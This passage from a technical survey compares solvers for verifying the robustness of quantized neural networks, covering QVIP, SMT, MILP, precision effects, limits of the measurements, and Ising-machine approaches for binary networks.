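What the solver can conclude without branching seems more important. A linear relaxation can show at once that 784 small changes together cannot lift a sum above a threshold, whereas a SAT solver has to work this out through thousands of adders and carries. Results on the easiest tasks fit this explanation. At radius 1, QVIP settled 99 images in 0.62 seconds, or about 6 milliseconds each, which leaves little time for a search. SMT, which also had interval bounds, needed 15 seconds. The published comparisons do not include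 search-node counts, so the explanation is likely but has not been tested by measurement.

Mistry and colleagues suggest that the single-threaded solver timed out on ACAS Xu because it got stuck in the wrong part of the search space. They then used eight threads to run several searches with different settings, which halved the number of timeouts, and they regard this as confirmation. The result does show that luck in the search matters, but eight searches still left four times as many tasks unsolved as SMT did, so something else must be involved. They also point out that the problem is NP-complete, but this applies equally to SMT and so can't explain the difference.

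The shape of the ACAS Xu networks may explain more. Their five 8-bit inputs amount to 40 bits, and once a SAT solver has fixed those, it can compute everything else. An image of 784 pixels with 8 bits each has 6,272. The sums in ACAS Xu have 5 or 50 products instead of 784, so the circuits are also smaller. This small size removes SMT's main handicap. The MILP's weakest point is its relaxation, which loosens at each of the six hidden layers. Mistry and colleagues did not use interval analysis to tighten it, and they name this as future work. Rerunning the MILP with computed ranges would show how much of the gap comes from the missing bounds.

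### What makes an instance hard

Zhang and colleagues also ran QVIP alone at larger radii and four precisions. The table shows the share of images QVIP settled within two hours on the network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Each entry covers about 50 images, and QVIP used 28 threads.

| Bits | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 6 | Radius 10 | Radius 20 | Radius 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
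| 4 | 100% | 45% | 26% | 33% | 75% | 89% |
| 6 | 96% | 24% | 4% | 10% | 30% | 74% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For 4 and 6 bits, the hardest radii lie in the middle, presumably close to the maximum robustness radius of many images.

QVIP also does worse on deeper networks. At radius 4 and on one thread, it settled 81% of the images for the 6-bit network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, but only 20% for the 6-bit network with hidden layers of 64 and 32. The two networks have nearly the same number of neurons after the input layer (110 and 106), so the second hidden layer, which adds slack to the relaxation, probably accounts for most of the difference.

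More surprisingly, the 10-bit network was by far the easiest to verify, even though a 10-bit neuron can need 64 times as many binary variables as a 4-bit neuron. The smaller network, with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, was also much easier to verify at higher precision. At radius 10, its solved images took an average of 346 seconds at 4 bits and 204 at 6 bits, but 0.54 at 8 bits and 0.92 at 10 bits.

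Zhang and colleagues found that the networks with more bits were also more robust, although all precisions classified digits about equally well. Radius 10 is close to the largest perturbation a 4-bit network can withstand but far below the limit for a 10-bit network, so robustness is easier to prove for the 10-bit network. The results at radius 30 fit this explanation. On the network with 100 hidden neurons, QVIP settled only 62% of the images at 8 bits but all of them at 4 bits, presumably because radius 30 was close to the 8-bit network's limit, while the 4-bit network had many counterexamples.

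Finer rounding probably also helps, as it did for QEBVerif's linear bounds, because the relaxation loses less at each layer. The experiment can't separate the two causes, but testing each image at a fixed fraction of its own maximum robustness radius could.

The link between precision and robustness is uncertain. It held for all three digit-classifier architectures, but Zhang and colleagues trained only one network for each architecture and precision. They also used quantization-aware training, which accounts for rounding while the network learns. Giacobbe and colleagues quantized networks after training and found that more bits could make a network either more or less robust.

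SMT solvers, by contrast, slow down as precision increases. Henzinger and colleagues cite a finding by Giacobbe and colleagues that leaving out the lowest bit of every variable halves the solver's average time. In a test by Mistry and colleagues, all SMT runs timed out once the format had more than two integer and two fractional bits, while the MILP's time stayed fairly stable. They explain that Gurobi stores every variable as a 64-bit floating-point number, so a wider format changes only the bounds. QVIP was compared with SMT only on 6-bit networks, so its advantage could be even larger than the table shows at 8 bits, the most common precision in practice.

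### How far the measurements reach

All of these tests suited an ILP, because the properties were linear and the networks clipped their values. None of the published comparisons here covers wrap-around or conditions on single bits, where SMT has its natural advantage. Zhang and colleagues say that further experiments would have to confirm their result for other kinds of quantized networks.

Zhang and colleagues used a 28-core server with 251 GB of memory. Mistry and colleagues used a four-core desktop with 16 GB and ran their single-threaded tests eight at a time, leaving about 2 GB for each. If the SMT runs that exhausted the memory were among these tests, some might have finished on a machine with more memory. Mistry and colleagues also acknowledge that their setup for the 800-image comparison differed slightly from that of Henzinger and colleagues.

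Speed also depends on the solver. When Henzinger and colleagues ran the older encoding of Giacobbe and colleagues with the newer SAT solver CaDiCaL instead of Lingeling, the number of solved digit images rose from 63 to 115 with the formulas unchanged. Their improved encoding then raised it to 318. The measurements above compare software from around 2020 to 2022, and newer versions could shift the ratio in either direction. A new version alone could easily erase a factor of 2.5 but is unlikely to erase one of several hundred.

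Low input precision can make a verification problem smaller than the network's size suggests. Mistry and colleagues store the pixels of most of their digit classifiers with four fractional bits. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each pixel has only 17 possible values, compared with 256 in the tests of Zhang and colleagues, so a solver has fewer inputs to rule out within the same real-valued radius. Success on a network with two layers of 256 neurons at the lower precision does not mean that the same network would be manageable with 8-bit pixels.

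The networks tested are small. QVIP's largest have 100 hidden neurons in one layer or 96 in two. Mistry and colleagues' largest has 512 hidden neurons and performs about 270,000 multiplications per image. EQV, which beat QVIP in a direct test, was tested on networks with up to 1,024 hidden neurons and about 670,000 multiplications, but settled few images at the largest radius tested. According to Henzinger and colleagues, a deep image classifier may need more than a billion operations for one image. Zhang and colleagues focus on small networks in safety-critical devices and expect larger ones to require approximations that give up completeness.

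### Ising machines

Some recent work replaces the conventional solver with an Ising machine, which searches for a low-energy state of many interacting binary units. This requires rewriting the verification task as an unconstrained quadratic function of binary variables, which *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* does for single-bit networks.

*Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) reports runs on a D-Wave quantum annealer and on Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a conventional chip built for the same kind of search. Fujitsu's machine was more accurate and more efficient, which the paper links to its denser connections between units. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formulation for a chip that computes inside its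 memory.

Both look for a perturbation that changes the network's answer. If the machine finds one, running the network once confirms it. Finding none proves robustness only if the machine has certainly reached the lowest possible energy, which a heuristic search can't guarantee. On their own, these machines are therefore better suited to finding counterexamples than to proving that none exist.

Li and colleagues, whose compact codes for step functions were described earlier, split the problem into two parts so that a proof remains possible. Solving the master problem gives a combination of binary choices, and a linear program checks whether it is consistent. If it isn't, the method adds a constraint that rules out every combination containing the conflict. In tests using Gurobi for the master problem, their improved constraints made this procedure 13 times as fast as the standard version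 on a network with four inputs and 24 hidden neurons.

The speedup relies on having few inputs. For a network with n inputs, each conflict involves at most n + 1 choices in one layer, given the choices in earlier layers. With four inputs, the limit is five, so one constraint excludes a huge number of combinations. With 784 pixels, the limit is 785. Most of the networks in this section have fewer neurons than that, so the limit guarantees nothing useful.

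For step functions with 64 steps in a digit classifier, the compact codes reduced the number of binary variables from 3,072 to 288, but increased the number of continuous variables from 112 to 3,184 and the number of nonzero coefficients from 12,834 to 31,842. This trade-off suits an Ising machine, but a conventional solver has to process the larger relaxation.

So far the hardware has shown no speed advantage on these problems. On small iris-flower classifiers, Gurobi solved the ordinary MILP in 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds, while an optical Ising machine took 1.8 to 12 milliseconds for the quadratic version. Li and colleagues cite QVIP but did not run it, and their main experiments use networks with ordinary ReLU or sigmoid activations, not quantized ones.
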